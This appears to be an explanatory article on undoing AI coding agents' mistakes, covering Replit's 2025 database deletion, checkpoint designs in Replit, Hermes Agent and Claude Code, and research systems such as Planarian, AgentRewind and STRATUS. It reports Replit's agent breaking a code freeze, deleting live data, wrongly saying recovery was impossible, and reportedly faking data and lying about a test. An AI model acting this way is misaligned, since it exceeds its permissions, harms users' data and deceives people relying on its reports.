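The script finished in 103 seconds, before the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The script also damaged the project's Git folder, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the version history stored there as unrecoverable. That history was a recovery copy kept inside the folder it was meant to protect, much like PocketOS's volume backups. Claude Code's rewind probably would not have helped, because it does not cover shell commands. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's post has since disappeared.

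The television case may not have involved an AI agent. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays a report by the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Its unnamed sources claimed that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The premiere was weeks away, on November 22. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the edit and that no AI was involved. TV4's programme director also said that a backup had failed, so editors are cutting the raw footage again and the season has moved to 2027.

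## Replit: restoring a project to a named checkpoint

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Replit's agent wiped a customer's live database. In that case, the customer recovered the data with the built-in rollback, which the agent had told him would not work.

Replit is a platform where people build and publish apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent nevertheless ran the command `npm run db:push` and reported that it had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the description in the program's code,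 which can delete tables.

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent claimed to have panicked when its queries returned nothing. SaaStr's *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* gives a more useful explanation. The development and live versions of the app shared a database, which SaaStr had not expected, so a mistake during development could affect the live records.

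### A wrong answer about recovery

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Nolan writes that Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson attributes the recovery to the platform's checkpoints. The accounts are consistent if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's checkpoints supplied the data. None of them gives the number of records recovered, though SaaStr calls the recovery successful.

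Replit had introduced the likely mechanism two months earlier. Soto (2025) describes it in *Replit App History*, written for Neon, the company that then hosted Replit's databases. Each checkpoint paired a saved version of the code with a moment in the database's history. Neon kept a record of all changes, typically for up to seven days, and could create a branch, a second version of the database as it stood at a chosen time. The branch shared unchanged data with the original, so Neon didn't have to copy everything. To roll back, Replit replaced the current database with the branch and restored the matching code and agent memory.

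The agent's command had therefore emptied only the current version of the database. The earlier version was in Neon's history, and Lemkin, unlike PocketOS, could restore it without waiting for anyone's staff.

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's public documentation, which correctly states that a rollback includes database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents.

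Users should not rely on an agent to determine whether recovery is possible. Its answer is ordinary model output, and in this case the model lacked the relevant information. A user who is wrongly told that recovery is impossible may start rebuilding by hand while the saved history expires. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim, and SaaStr recommends recovery procedures that do not depend on the AI's knowledge.

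Replit's remedy was to make the agent search the documentation, which should help, but documentation can be out of date. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes restoring the development database as an option that is off by default, while the newer *Data recovery* describes it as part of every checkpoint rollback. An agent that finds only the older page could give a wrong answer again. The confirmation dialog is a better source because it lists what the rollback will affect.

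### What Replit changed

On July 20, Masad announced that Replit had begun giving each app separate development and production databases. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. According to NDTV, he promised a refund for Lemkin and a postmortem as well. On August 8, Replit (2025) listed "rollback suggestions" among its new features.

The planning mode did not give Lemkin the code freeze he wanted. SaaStr doubts that the mode can enforce a freeze while the agent is building. The Register reports that the agent broke another freeze on July 20, seconds after Lemkin complained that nobody could enforce one.

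Separating the databases is the stronger protection. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the new name, publishing deletes the column's contents.

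### Replit's present checkpoints

Replit's agent creates a checkpoint after finishing a feature, making significant progress on a long task or testing a change, and before trying to fix a critical error. Each checkpoint has a timestamp, an AI-written description and a note of what changed. It saves the project's files, installed packages and settings, the conversation, the agent's memory of the project, and the contents of the connected development database.

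To roll back, the user opens the list of checkpoints, picks one by its description, selects "Rollback to here" and confirms. Replit advises checking afterwards that the files, database and conversation match the checkpoint. A rollback doesn't reverse payments or other changes in outside services, and a restored agent may repeat them.

The rollback removes everything done after the checkpoint, including good work. The later checkpoints remain available at first, so a user who has gone back too far can roll forward. Once the user makes a new change, those checkpoints become a separate branch of the project's history.

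Separating the databases also changed what a rollback can repair. Lemkin's app had only one database, so one rollback restored the live records. Today a checkpoint rollback does not affect production data, which has its own recovery tool. By default, the owner can return the production database to any second in the past seven days, and some plans extend this to 28 days. Before restoring it, the owner can view the old tables without changing anything.

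Replit warns that after such a restore the owner can go further back but not forward again. The restore also replaces all the live data. If an error happens at noon and the owner restores the database at five o'clock to its state before the error, the afternoon's legitimate orders are lost too. The restore doesn't change the code, so the owner may also have to roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

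### A separate Git history

Replit stores the agent's checkpoints in the project's own Git history, alongside the commits that programmers make deliberately. Git is a program that records successive versions of a project's files, and each recorded version is called a commit.

Some coding agents, such as Cline, instead keep a second Git history outside the project. Aider commits to the project's normal history and offers an undo command, while OpenHands runs the agent in an isolated environment that the user can throw away. This comparison comes from *Checkpoints Are Recovery, Not History* (Bob, 2026), which was written by an AI agent with its own blog and relies largely on the products' documentation.

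Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes how Hermes Agent keeps a separate history. All projects share one store in the user's home folder, where Git keeps only one copy of identical file contents. Hermes saves a checkpoint before the agent edits a file with its file tools or runs a listed destructive terminal command, such as `rm`, which deletes files. It saves at most one checkpoint per folder per conversation turn.

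A rollback then takes four steps:

1. Hermes verifies that the chosen checkpoint exists, so that it doesn't begin a restore it cannot finish.
2. It saves the present state. If the user has picked the wrong checkpoint, this copy makes it possible to undo the rollback.
3. It restores the files.
4. It removes the last turn of the conversation, so that the agent's context better matches the files.

An exact restore has to bring back the old files and remove any created since the checkpoint. Bob points out in *Git Is an Agent Database* that a common Git command restores the old files but leaves the new ones in place.

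Hermes also tries to protect the user's own work. Whenever its file tools write a file, it records a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. During a rollback, it skips any file that no longer matches the last recorded hash, assuming the user has edited it, and lists the skipped files. By this rule, it would also skip a file that the agent had changed through a terminal command. To undo that change, the user would need the full restore, which overwrites everything.

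Removing one turn from the conversation may not be enough. If the checkpoint is five turns old, the context still describes four turns of work that the files no longer contain, unless the user rewinds further.

### What the checkpoints miss

Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, but rewinding to a saved state does not undo changes made by shell commands. According to Anthropic, it usually does not undo edits by subagents either, the helper agents to which the main agent passes parts of a task. Rewinding also skips files that are links to other files, and it generally misses changes made outside the current session, whether by the user or by another session.

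| | Replit | Hermes Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves | At milestones and before critical fixes | Before the first file edit or listed command in a turn | Before each user prompt |
| Label | AI-written description | The tool or command about to run | The user's prompt |
| Important gaps | Production data | Files over 10 MB, nested Git projects, files in containers | Shell changes, most subagent edits, linked files |

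Hermes covers some terminal commands that Claude Code misses, but only if the user has turned on checkpoints. If a checkpoint fails to save, the agent doesn't stop, so it may carry out a deletion without one.

### An error at step 3, found at step 9

Suppose the online shop with the missing lamp asks a coding agent to improve its website. Steps 1 and 2 go well. At step 3 the agent writes code that refunds the whole order whenever any item is missing. At step 9 an employee tries the site and sees an $80 refund for one missing $40 lamp.

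| Step | Change | Relation to the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adds the refund calculation | Contains the error | Rewrite it |
| 4 | Adds a refund button that runs the calculation | Uses it directly | None once step 3 is correct |
| 5 | Translates the help page into French | None | Keep it |
| 6 | Adds an automatic test that expects $80 | Copies a wrong result | Rewrite the test |
| 7 | Repairs the login page | None | Keep it |
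| 8 | Saves a list of refunds owed to customers | Copies wrong results | Recalculate the list |

Returning to a checkpoint from the end of step 2 removes the error and all its consequences. It also discards the French help page and the login repair. The agent has to redo both and may do them differently or less well.

Selective reversal keeps the good work, but someone has to know which later steps used the bad edit, and how. The refund button needs no change because it runs whatever calculation is in place. The test and the list contain copies of the wrong amounts, which stay wrong after the calculation is fixed. Git can reverse a single commit and reports a conflict if later commits changed the same lines, but it can't detect that the $80 in the test came from step 3. The test would then fail on the correct calculation, and an agent told to make every test pass might put the error back.

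Some databases can trace part of this dependence. According to eterDB's *Postgres with undo*, a vendor's description of a modified PostgreSQL, the database can reverse one transaction and identify later ones that read its data, so the owner can reverse them together. This method suits programs that read specific rows for specific purposes. An agent, however, keeps its earlier work in its context, so every step after the third, even the French translation, may count as having read the bad edit. A person or a set of tests still has to decide which steps really depended on it.

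As a middle way in this example, the user can save the present state, return to the end of step 2, and then restore the help page and the login page from the saved copy, since Nous Research lets users restore single files. This works if each page has its own file. If the agent put the login repair and the refund calculation in the same file, someone has to pick out the right lines.

The problem is much easier when the unwanted work comes last. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* gives the example of a first prompt that reorganizes a file and a second that adds tests. Rewinding to the second prompt removes the tests and keeps the reorganized file.

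### How often to save and how long to keep it

The employee can return to the end of step 2 only if a checkpoint exists there. If the employee requested all the changes in one prompt, Claude Code has only the state from before step 1. Hermes would also have one checkpoint for the folder, saved before the first change. Replit might have a checkpoint from the end of step 2 if the agent treated that step as a finished feature. Saving before every step would limit the loss, but it takes more storage and produces a longer list of checkpoints to search.

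The label determines how easy that search is. Hermes labels such as "before write_file" are accurate but give little information about the work, so the user has to compare the files. Replit's descriptions are easier to read, but the same AI that writes them may have misunderstood the task. After step 3, an agent might well write "Added refund calculation for missing items", which doesn't reveal the mistake. A recovery label should name the last thing somebody checked and the next change, for example "login tested, before refund calculation".

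Nous Research had checkpoints on by default in Hermes in March 2026, but has since turned them off by default because most users never roll back and the store takes up considerable space over time. An earlier version also failed to delete old checkpoints, so the store could grow without limit. Hermes now keeps up to 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total, and by default it deletes the checkpoints of projects that nobody has touched for seven days. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session.

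Such limits are a problem when errors are discovered late. If the agent makes a mistake in the first turn of a Hermes project and changes files in each of the next 20, the checkpoint from before the mistake is gone. Replit notes that lengthening the retention period afterwards cannot recreate expired history.

Bob therefore recommends checkpoints only for short-term recovery. Good work should go into a Git commit with a message that explains the reason for the change. Other people can review the commit, and it outlasts the session. Anthropic gives similar advice.

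### Checkpoints that already contain the error

An intact checkpoint is useless if it already contains the error. In the shop, every checkpoint after step 3 contains the wrong calculation, though the one after step 6 would pass the new test. Restoring the most recent checkpoint, the obvious choice, would not change the refunds.

Replit reduces this risk by saving after the agent has tested its changes. But the tests are reliable only if the agent does them properly. According to The Register, Lemkin complained that the agent had hidden bugs behind invented data and reports and had lied about a test. If the agent had saved a checkpoint then, the checkpoint's description could have repeated the false result.

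In some parts of its interface, Replit lets users preview a checkpoint before restoring it. In the 2025 version that Soto describes, a preview ran the old code on a branch of the database, so using it could not damage the live app. Trying a refund in previews of successive checkpoints would show the employee where the error began. The employee has to test the faulty function itself, because the home page would look normal at every checkpoint.

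### Two agents in one workspace

Developers often run several agents on one project. If one agent makes an error while working on the shop's refunds and another is redesigning the product pages in the same folder, restoring the whole folder to a point before the error also removes the new pages.

Claude Code limits this damage by tracking only files edited in the current session. The product pages survive unless both agents changed the same file. If they did, rewinding the first agent's session can restore a version without the second agent's lines.

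Hermes's fingerprints distinguish the user's edits from the agent's, but two Hermes agents in one folder may count as the same writer. For parallel work, Nous Research recommends Git worktrees, which give each agent its own folder and line of commits. A user can then roll back one agent's work without affecting the other's. Someone has to merge the results later and resolve any conflicts.

Merging is difficult for the many Replit users who don't program. In the forum thread *Rollback Disabled and Suggestion to Create a New Chat*, someone apparently on Replit's staff explains that the company disabled rollback for projects with several chats because the chats started from different commits, which led to conflicts. Many users could not manage these conflicts, thought they had wiped their code and asked for support.

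Separate folders do not isolate agents that share a database. On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original, the copy and their published versions all read and wrote the same data. Restoring that database for one app would have removed the other's recent records. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026.

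## Planarian: restoring local files and reversing remote changes together

Replit can roll back an app's development database because it controls the database as well as the files. Many agents also change services that belong to someone else, which neither the agent nor its user can restore from a saved copy. Planarian, which Guo and colleagues released in September 2026, restores the files and programs on the agent's machine from saved copies and reverses changes to outside services with compensating actions.

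### Sagas and the order of compensation

Gray described compensating transactions in 1981, and *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) presented a general procedure based on them for transactions that run for hours or days. A database usually locks the data a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so a long transaction delays others that need the same data. *SAGAS* proposed splitting the long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect and releases its locks as soon as it finishes.

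For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction: C1 for T1, C2 for T2, and so on. The system guarantees that either all the steps finish or it compensates for the finished ones in reverse order. If a saga stops during T4, the database rolls back T4 as it would any unfinished transaction, and the system then runs C3, C2 and C1.

In the example of the shop's faulty refund, suppose the shop's database also has a refunds table, and the agent adds an entry to it before calling the payment service.

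| Step | What changes | Before | After | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Lamps delivered, in the order record | 2 | 0 | C1: set the value back to 2 |
| T2 | Entry 17 in the refunds table | No entry | $80 | C2: delete entry 17 |
| T3 | Amount paid to the customer | $0 | $80 | C3: charge the customer $80 |
| T4 | Email about the refund | Not sent | Sent | None |

If an employee stops the agent just before the email, recovery begins with C3, which charges the customer $80. C2 then deletes entry 17, and C1 sets the number of lamps back to two. Recovery runs in this order because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If entry 17 records which card received the $80, deleting it first would erase the information needed to charge that card.

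Once the email has gone out, recovery can still run C3, C2 and C1, but the email has no inverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a check by stopping payment. They concede that firing a missile may be impossible to undo.

A designer can reduce this problem by putting the email last, so that it never goes out if an earlier step fails. In the shop, however, the agent completes all four steps, and the saga ends normally with the wrong result.

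A compensating transaction can also fail, for example because it tries to read a file that does not exist. Running it again will probably produce the same error, so the saga can neither finish nor go back. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose keeping an alternative version of the program that does the same job differently, or asking a programmer to fix the fault by hand. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, since the saga holds no locks while it waits and other people can keep using the database, although they may be working with data that is only partly repaired.

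### GoEX and SagaLLM

In a conventional saga, programmers know the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the language model write the compensations too. GoEX is designed to let people supervise an agent by judging the results of its code, which is often much easier than judging the code before it runs. Judging afterwards is acceptable only if the user can undo a bad result or knows that the possible harm is limited, so GoEX offers an "undo" operation and "damage confinement".

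GoEX keeps a table that pairs actions with the actions that reverse them. A developer can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the actions listed there. Otherwise the model proposes a reverse action, and GoEX records whether it worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake per kind of action, but even one is too many if the action deletes a company's only copy of its data.

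GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. The model can write a reverse command, which GoEX first tests on a small imitation of the database, or GoEX can leave the transaction open until the user approves the result. An open transaction can always be reversed, but it slows the database and can make other users wait.

Damage confinement is for actions such as sending email, which nobody can undo after a short time. The user might allow the agent to read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues describe a working program but give no figures on how often its undo operation succeeds.

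*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. In its main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000, with two flights, two hotels and a train. The compensating action for each booking is to cancel it, which may incur a fee. SagaLLM also records the dependencies between bookings. If the train booking fails, it can use these records to find the bookings that need cancelling, then replan only that part of the trip. It stores confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the models' contexts, because a model may lose them during a long task.

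Chang and Geng tested planning more than cancellation. In one puzzle, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when a flight is delayed by three hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and served dinner half an hour late, although the instructions ruled out both. The result supports having a separate agent check the plan. But the puzzle involves no bookings, so it provides little evidence of how well compensation works.

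### What a statepoint contains

Planarian calls its saved states statepoints. Each one contains a copy of the files and running processes in the agent's sandbox, along with a written description and a record of earlier attempts that help somebody choose which statepoint to restore. For outside services, it stores only a position in the list of calls the agent has made. To return to that position, Planarian undoes every later call.

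A user, the harness or the agent itself can ask Planarian for a snapshot, a rollback or a fork.

A snapshot creates a statepoint. Planarian blocks new tool calls and waits for running ones to finish. It then freezes the processes in the sandbox, saves them and the files, records the position in the list of calls, and lets the processes continue. If any step fails, Planarian does not treat the statepoint as valid. Without the pause, the shop's agent could change the order record during the snapshot, and the statepoint would combine files from before the change with a call position from after it.

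To roll back to a statepoint, Planarian stops the sandbox and runs the compensating actions for all calls made since then, starting with the most recent. It then restores the files. It restores the processes last, so they cannot act on a half-restored system. In the shop, a rollback to "before the refund" would remove the faulty report and set the order record back to two lamps.

A fork copies the local part of a statepoint into a new sandbox, where the agent can try another approach while the original stays unchanged. Outside services are harder to fork, because two attempts that change the same order record would interfere with each other. Planarian lets the forked sandbox use a service only if the service can create a separate branch of its data, as Neon's databases can.

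Copying a large sandbox in full each time would make frequent snapshots slow, so Planarian keeps files on ZFS, a file system that writes changed data to a new place and leaves the old data intact. A snapshot then only has to record which data was current. For processes, Planarian uses CRIU, a program that writes a process's memory to disk.

CRIU can save only the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint, but it normally has to copy all of it in the first checkpoint after a restore. This is because the operating system marks all restored memory as changed, and a safety check in CRIU also forces a full copy in case the older checkpoint belongs to a different process. Planarian clears the marks before the process resumes and adjusts the checkpoint's recorded time so that the check passes. In a test with 8 GB of memory, this made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times as fast as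 CRIU's incremental method. This saves the most time for agents that restore often because they are trying many alternatives.

### Saving the old row together with the change

Planarian reverses remote changes through what Guo and colleagues call a state proxy, a gateway between the harness and the service. The proxy uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It checks whether it can make each incoming call reversible, and rejects the call if it cannot. Otherwise it rewrites the call and forwards it to the service. After the service has carried out the call, the proxy adds the compensating action to an undo log.

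Guo and colleagues built a proxy for databases that accept commands in SQL, the standard database language. When the shop's agent sends a command to set the number of delivered lamps to zero, the proxy replaces it with a sequence:

1. Save the affected row, which still shows two lamps, in a separate table.
2. Run the agent's command.
3. Save the key of each row the command affected, meaning the value that identifies the row.

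Planarian undoes an update or a deletion by writing the saved rows back. The new entry in the refunds table has no earlier version, so Planarian uses the saved key to delete it.

The database runs the sequence as one transaction and keeps either all of the results or none, so a crash cannot leave the agent's change in place without the values needed to reverse it. Saving the rows in a separate request beforehand would be riskier. If the agent wants to delete all cancelled orders, and a customer cancels another just after the proxy has saved its copies, the deletion would remove that order too and the proxy would have no copy of it. A single transaction prevents this if the database is set to keep out other people's changes while it runs. If the database's reply is lost, the proxy has no confirmation of whether the change took place.

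Each type of service needs its own rules, and the prototype has them only for SQL databases. For the refund, a programmer would have to write a rule that stores the payment's reference number and specifies how to charge the money back. No such rule is possible for the email, so the proxy would refuse to send it. The shop would then have to send the email without going through the proxy, or hold it until somebody had checked the whole task.

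The proxy also can't reverse calls that bypass it. If the sandbox had internet access and contained a token like the one PocketOS's agent found, an agent might use a shell command to send a deletion request directly to the service, and the undo log would have no record of the deletion.

### When somebody else has changed the row

Writing an old value back is safe only if nobody else has changed the row since. Suppose the agent changes the number of delivered lamps from two to zero, and an employee who has spoken to the courier then corrects it to one. Rolling back the agent's work would overwrite the employee's correct figure with two.

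Guo and colleagues assume that other users of the service do not affect the data that the agent can read and change, and Planarian guarantees consistency only under that assumption. It may hold for a test database or a personal calendar, but not for a shop's live database, which customers and employees change all day.

Garcia-Molina and Salem had already warned against writing old values back. In their example, a transaction reserves a seat on a flight. Its compensation should subtract one from the number of reservations rather than restore the old total, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled since then.

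The same applies to the shop's stock. Suppose the shop has 10 lamps and the agent, believing that two never left the warehouse, raises the number to 12. A customer then buys three, which leaves nine. Writing back the old value would give 10, as if the sale had never happened. Subtracting the two lamps that the agent added gives the correct count, seven.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call compensation sound if the database ends up as though the later transactions had run without the undone one. This is guaranteed if the compensation commutes with every later operation, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Subtracting 2 commutes with subtracting 3, but setting a value to 10 does not, because the result is 7 if the value is set first and 10 if it is set last.

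Subtraction cannot correct decisions that people or programs made on the basis of the wrong number. Korth and colleagues describe a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. One transaction reserves the last five, so the system turns away a customer who wants three. Cancelling the five reservations returns the total to 95, but if they had never been made, the customer would have got the three seats and the total would be 98. Korth and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable, although it is not sound by their definition.

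Handling such consequences is partly a matter of policy. When a customer returns a purchase, for example, the shop has to decide whether to cancel the restocking order it placed with a supplier.

Subtraction can't repair the number of delivered lamps, because it isn't a running total. A more cautious proxy could check whether the row still holds the zero that the agent wrote and, if it doesn't, ask an employee. Hermes Agent does something similar when it skips files that the user has edited. Planarian's proxy records the keys of the changed rows but not their new values, so it would have to save those too to make this check.

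### What the agent knows after a restore

After a rollback, the agent's context still describes work that no longer exists. Planarian leaves this text in place and gives the harness a note to add. The note says that a rollback has happened, describes the restored state and summarizes the results of earlier attempts from that point. The shop's agent might learn that the record again shows two lamps delivered, and that the previous attempt wrongly counted both as missing.

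Describing only the restored state to an agent would often not be enough, because the agent may repeat a faulty plan, as it would have in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The agent also needs an accurate account of its earlier attempt. The shop's agent may mistakenly record its handling of the complaint as a success, so somebody who has reread the complaint has to correct the account.

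*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with the old context differently. It saves the context and the workspace files each time the model is about to make a decision. A stuck agent can ask for a list of these checkpoints, choose one and write a short note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and context to that checkpoint, discarding everything after it, and inserts the note.

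AgentRewind cannot undo effects outside the workspace. If the shop's agent went back to a point before the refund, it could learn only from its own note that it had already paid.

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing collections. Each task has between five and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The agent cannot see the requirements. When it submits its work, it learns only the first one it has not met, and can then try again. A run ends when the agent succeeds or when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. All the tasks can be solved without rolling back, but many include ordinary operations that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a column from a database.

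The researchers compared four ways of responding to a rejected submission, using two models from OpenAI:

| Response | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the present state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Go back with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

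One task shows why going back partway can be better than starting again. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, including six that were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there could not recreate their exact contents. An agent that started again recovered the files but lost the repairs each time, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the task.

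Zhuang and colleagues also restarted 50 failed runs twice each from the same files and context, once with an agent that could only continue and once with an agent that could go back. Both agents knew that the earlier work had failed repeatedly. The agent that could only continue completed 8% of the tasks, and the one that could go back completed 30%.

They then tested AgentRewind with GPT-5.4, removing one part at a time. Success fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when the system did not restore the files, to 51.2% without the notes, and to 65.9% when it left the old context in place. The last result suggests, though only indirectly, that Planarian may do worse because it keeps the old context. Planarian adds its own description of the restored state, and Guo and colleagues did not test it on MettleBench.

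In these tests, a program also told the agents that their work was wrong and which requirement they had missed. The shop's agent has no such help, and the tests by Hu and colleagues showed that agents seldom notice their own errors without it.

### Planarian's costs and the game score

Guo and colleagues mainly measured how much time Planarian adds. They recorded the commands an agent issued during a set of tasks, then replayed them with and without Planarian so that differences in the model's behaviour could not affect the timing. In two tests they also compared Planarian with a version that saved a full snapshot each time.

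| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

Planarian's overhead is low partly because it can take snapshots while the harness waits for the model's next reply. The effect is clear in a further test, where a program explored many alternative solutions to the nine administration tasks. The full-snapshot version spent ten times as long on snapshots as Planarian but took only 9% longer overall. A faster model would leave less waiting time for snapshots, so the difference in total time would grow.

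The database test is the most relevant to the shop because it is the only one in which Planarian reversed changes to an outside service. Planarian took a snapshot after every request and later rolled back both the sandbox and the database. The extra SQL commands made each request take about 1.3 times as long but added less than 0.3% to the total time, since agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

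Planarian's most striking result was in a version of Mario, where an agent that could return to earlier statepoints scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as an agent without them. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the agent with statepoints scored 1.4 times as much. Rollback may not explain all of the gain, because taking snapshots without ever rolling back also raised the score somewhat. Guo and colleagues ran that comparison because pausing to take snapshots can affect the timing of the game.

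The game score measures exploration. When the character dies, the agent goes back and tries another move, and nobody outside the game is affected. Repairing harm in the shop means correcting records that other people use and recovering money already paid out. The evaluation does not measure how often Planarian could do this after a real mistake, or how many ordinary requests the proxy refuses because it can't reverse them. A shop would need to know the refusal rate before relying on the proxy, since every refusal leaves part of a task undone.

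## STRATUS: undoing failed repairs of cloud systems

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. They try a repair, measure whether the service has become worse, and if so reverse the repair and try another. Planarian, by contrast, rolls back only when a user, the harness or the agent asks it to, so one of them first has to notice that something went wrong.

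Large online services run many programs on many machines, and some part is usually broken. Engineers make repairs by restarting programs, changing settings or moving work to healthy machines, but a mistaken repair can turn a small fault into an outage. Chen and colleagues report from experience that this risk is a main barrier to letting agents make repairs on their own.

### Four agents and a stack

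The detection agent reads logs and records of user requests to check whether something is wrong. The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. An ordinary program with fixed rules decides which agent runs next. Only the mitigation and undo agents can change the system, and a lock prevents them from working at the same time.

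STRATUS works on systems that run on Kubernetes, a platform for managing programs across many machines. An operator gives Kubernetes a description of the desired state, such as "three copies of the search service", and Kubernetes starts and stops programs until the system matches it. Many changes are easy to undo because STRATUS can save the old description and give it back to Kubernetes later.

STRATUS keeps the mitigation agent's actions and the recorded states on a stack, a list with the newest entry on top. As in a saga, the undo agent reverses the newest action first. It makes no choices of its own and continues until the stack is empty. It restores only the settings that the mitigation agent changed, so customers' orders from the same period are not lost.

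Some actions cannot be undone. STRATUS blocks the deletion of namespaces (groups of programs and settings) and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. It also simulates commands before running them where Kubernetes allows it.

### The safety condition

Chen and colleagues call their safety condition Transactional Non-Regression. In words, a repair attempt may not leave the system worse than it found it. To make "worse" precise, they give every state s of the system a severity μ:

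μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of violated service agreements (such as a promised response time) and L the number of unhealthy machines. Somebody has to choose the positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Each repair attempt is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. The mitigation agent records the state before the repair.
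2. It runs its commands in order.
3. It compares the severity before and after. If the system is still running and μ(after) ≤ μ(before), the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Let b be the severity when the detection agent first finds the fault. Transactional Non-Regression means that the severity μ(s) is at most b in every state s outside a running transaction. The proof is by induction over these states. The severity starts at b, and reading logs doesn't change it. A repair that is kept has not raised the severity, and reversing a repair restores the previous state, so no step can take the severity above b.

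The severity may rise during a transaction. For example, moving work off a machine might raise it from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. The rule permits this because it compares only the severity at the start and the end. In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs a faulty version of a program, and the severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The guarantee doesn't cover this peak because the other agents never see it, though customers might see it. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for safer automatic repairs, similarly warns that a reversible action can cause harm before it is undone.

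### A repair that makes things worse

Suppose the online shop's website consists of several services that share a database. Search, recommendations and order history stop working because an update gave them the wrong port, the number that identifies the database's connection point. Each failing service raises one alert with a weight of 1, and nothing else is wrong, so the severity is 3.

The mitigation agent wrongly concludes that the three services have an outdated password, and changes the database's password to the one it expects them to use. The services still can't connect, and now login and checkout fail too. The severity rises from 3 to 5, so the undo agent restores the old password, which brings the severity back to 3. On the next attempt, the mitigation agent has a note about the failed repair. It compares the settings of working and failing services, finds the wrong port and corrects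 it. The severity falls to 0, and the repair stays in place.

Without the undo, the correct repair would have failed as well. All five services would have had the right port but the wrong password.

A sample run in the paper shows a similar effect. A hotel booking application could not start its databases because their six storage definitions were missing. The mitigation agent created one with the wrong storage provider, a setting that Kubernetes locks after creation. The undo agent deleted the faulty definition, and on the second attempt the mitigation agent created all six correctly.

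In that run, failed health checks triggered the undo, and STRATUS did not compare severity scores. It accepts a repair only if the alerts have cleared, test requests succeed and the system's components are healthy. The formal rule is more lenient because it also keeps a repair that leaves the severity unchanged.

### What the guarantee assumes

The lock blocks only other STRATUS agents, so an undo could overwrite a change that an employee made in the meantime, as with Planarian. The proof also assumes that the severity changes only when an agent acts. If a disk fails while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, the severity can rise above b although no agent has done anything wrong.

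The guarantee also requires the undo to restore the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues concede that this is difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, treats emails and payments as irreversible.

The limit of 20 commands keeps each transaction short and simple enough to reverse. It has little effect on performance, since agents in the tests gained hardly anything from more than 15 steps.

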